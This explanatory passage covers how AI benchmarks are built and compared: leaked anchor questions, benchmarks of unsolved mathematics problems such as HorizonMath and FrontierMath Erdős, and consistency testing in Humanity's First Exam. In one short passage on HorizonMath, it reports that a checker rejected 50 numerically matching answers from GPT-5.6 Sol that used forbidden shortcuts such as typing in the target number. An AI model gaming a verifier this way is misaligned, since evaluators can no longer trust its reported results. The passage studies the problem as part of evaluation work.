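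Anchors stay in use longer than other questions, so they have more time to leak. Suppose the new model's true ability is 1, and it answers 88% of the anchors correctly only because it has trained on them. It answers 27% of the new questions correctly. The formula still estimates its ability at 2, and so puts the difficulty of the new questions at 3 instead of 2. This lowers the older model's predicted score on version 2 from 27% to 12%.

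A tester can look for anchors that have suddenly become easier than the rest, but this won't help if all the anchors have leaked together. Replacing some of the anchors in each version limits their exposure, but errors then accumulate, because comparing the first version with the fifth depends on four links. If the links' errors are independent and each has a standard error of 0.1, the combined standard error is 0.2.

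Anchors also become less informative as models improve. When a model gets 25 of 50 anchors correct, one more correct answer raises its estimated ability by 0.08. When it gets 48 correct, one more raises the estimate by 0.7, so one lucky answer can change the comparison considerably.

Templates partly solve this, since a generator can replace each anchor with a new item from the same template. But the benchmark maker has to confirm that the new items are equally difficult, and a model trained on similar questions would still have an advantage.

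### Problems that nobody has solved

A benchmark maker can use unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check. These need no answer key, which could contain errors, and no model can have memorised a solution that doesn't exist yet.

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a set of 113 problems from the research literature. AI agents searched for candidates, and human experts narrowed the list. Ten problems already have solutions and serve as a comparison. The other 103 require an exact formula for a number known only approximately, an improvement on a published result, or an object nobody has found.

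One of them is about Latin squares of order 10, which are 10 × 10 grids in which each of ten symbols appears once in every row and column. Two squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces each of the 100 possible ordered pairs exactly once. The task is to find three squares that are all orthogonal to each other. Nobody knows whether three such squares exist, but a short program can check any proposal. If none exist, no model will ever solve the problem, so it can't help rank models.

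GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest setting, solved 13 of the 113 problems, including six of the unsolved ones. GPT-5.4 Pro found three of those six. Mathematical experts verified all six, because automatic checking is less complete for formulas than for objects like Latin squares. The checking program accepts a formula if its value matches the known number to up to 20 digits, which is strong evidence but not a proof. A language model also rejects answers that use forbidden shortcuts, such as typing in the number itself. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran in the coding program Codex, this check rejected 50 answers that matched numerically.

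*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a project led by Google DeepMind, states problems in the language of the proof checker Lean. It contains 1,642 open conjectures, and its maintainers have frozen a set of 100 for comparing models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two specialised proving systems solved none of the 100 in initial runs. By late 2026, the maintainers had reclassified 17 as solved, although three of those had already been solved before the set was frozen.

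Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have fixed 291 statements that didn't match the intended mathematics. An audit of a separate set of 100 statements, mostly solved problems and simple checks, found 14 that didn't match their source. Four of these couldn't be proved as written. Models help find such errors, since an unexpectedly easy proof often means the statement is wrong.

Fifty of the 68 problems in Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark use statements from this collection. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős problems, chose the 68 from 652 that were open in August 2026. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each attempted every problem once, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five in total, at a cost of more than $220,000.

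By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. Adamczewski and Bloom write in the same paper that such announcements can't replace a benchmark, because companies report their successes but not their failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts they made, what these cost or how much people helped.

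| Collection | Unsolved at the start | Solved by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HorizonMath | 103 | 6, by the models tested |
| *Formal Conjectures*, frozen set | 100 | 17, by anyone, including 3 solved earlier |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 17, by anyone |

These collections are hard enough for current models but poor for ranking them. Four of the five models in Epoch AI's first run scored zero. A score of zero on 68 problems is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%, so those four models might differ considerably in ability. For the same reason, GPT-6 Astra's 3% doesn't clearly separate it from them.

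Each problem also loses much of its value once somebody publishes a solution. Epoch AI plans to compare later models only on problems that were still unsolved at the models' training cutoffs. For a model trained on everything published by the end of October, this would leave 51 of the 68 problems.

Benchmarks made of unsolved problems still require expert work. FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch AI pays mathematicians to write, had grown to 50 problems by the end of July. Epoch AI removed two of the earlier problems because their verifiers couldn't reliably recognise correct solutions, and later another because it was no longer confident that a small enough solution existed.

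Experts also have to judge whether a problem is worth solving. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes a conjecture that its proposer, Will Brian, had tried several times to prove since 2019. Epoch AI later removed the conjecture because it wasn't notable enough.

Deciding who solved a problem can also be difficult. Researchers working with AI solved a problem about a symmetry group called M₂₃, and one of them said it would probably be impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch AI now uses a "human + AI" label for problems that people probably wouldn't have solved without AI but that AI didn't solve on its own.

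### Asking easy questions repeatedly

A test can also separate strong models without being difficult, by measuring how consistently they answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants.

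The researchers wrote new questions and kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Like EternalMath's filter, this removes only the easiest questions. Reviewers also required each question to be simple and familiar, and it had to be surprising for a leading model to miss it.

The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, so this score barely separates them. The researchers also used a stricter measure, which gives a model credit for a family of questions only if it answers them correctly and consistently. By this measure, the same five models scored between 80.5% and 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the leader as GPT-6.2 Astra. The highest and lowest of these five scores differ by about 12 points.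 With 136 families, the standard error of that difference is about four points, so the gap is probably real.

Part of the drop is arithmetic. A model that answers each question correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. The stricter measure magnifies small differences in error rates that matter to anyone who needs a model to work every time, but it doesn't reveal a new kind of failure.

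A generated benchmark could measure consistency on expert questions in the same way. Ten items from one EternalMath template are a poor measure of how much mathematics a model knows, but they could measure how reliably it applies one result. The results would be informative only if the model made occasional mistakes, and text questions may not cause enough of them. In Humanity's First Exam, 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text.
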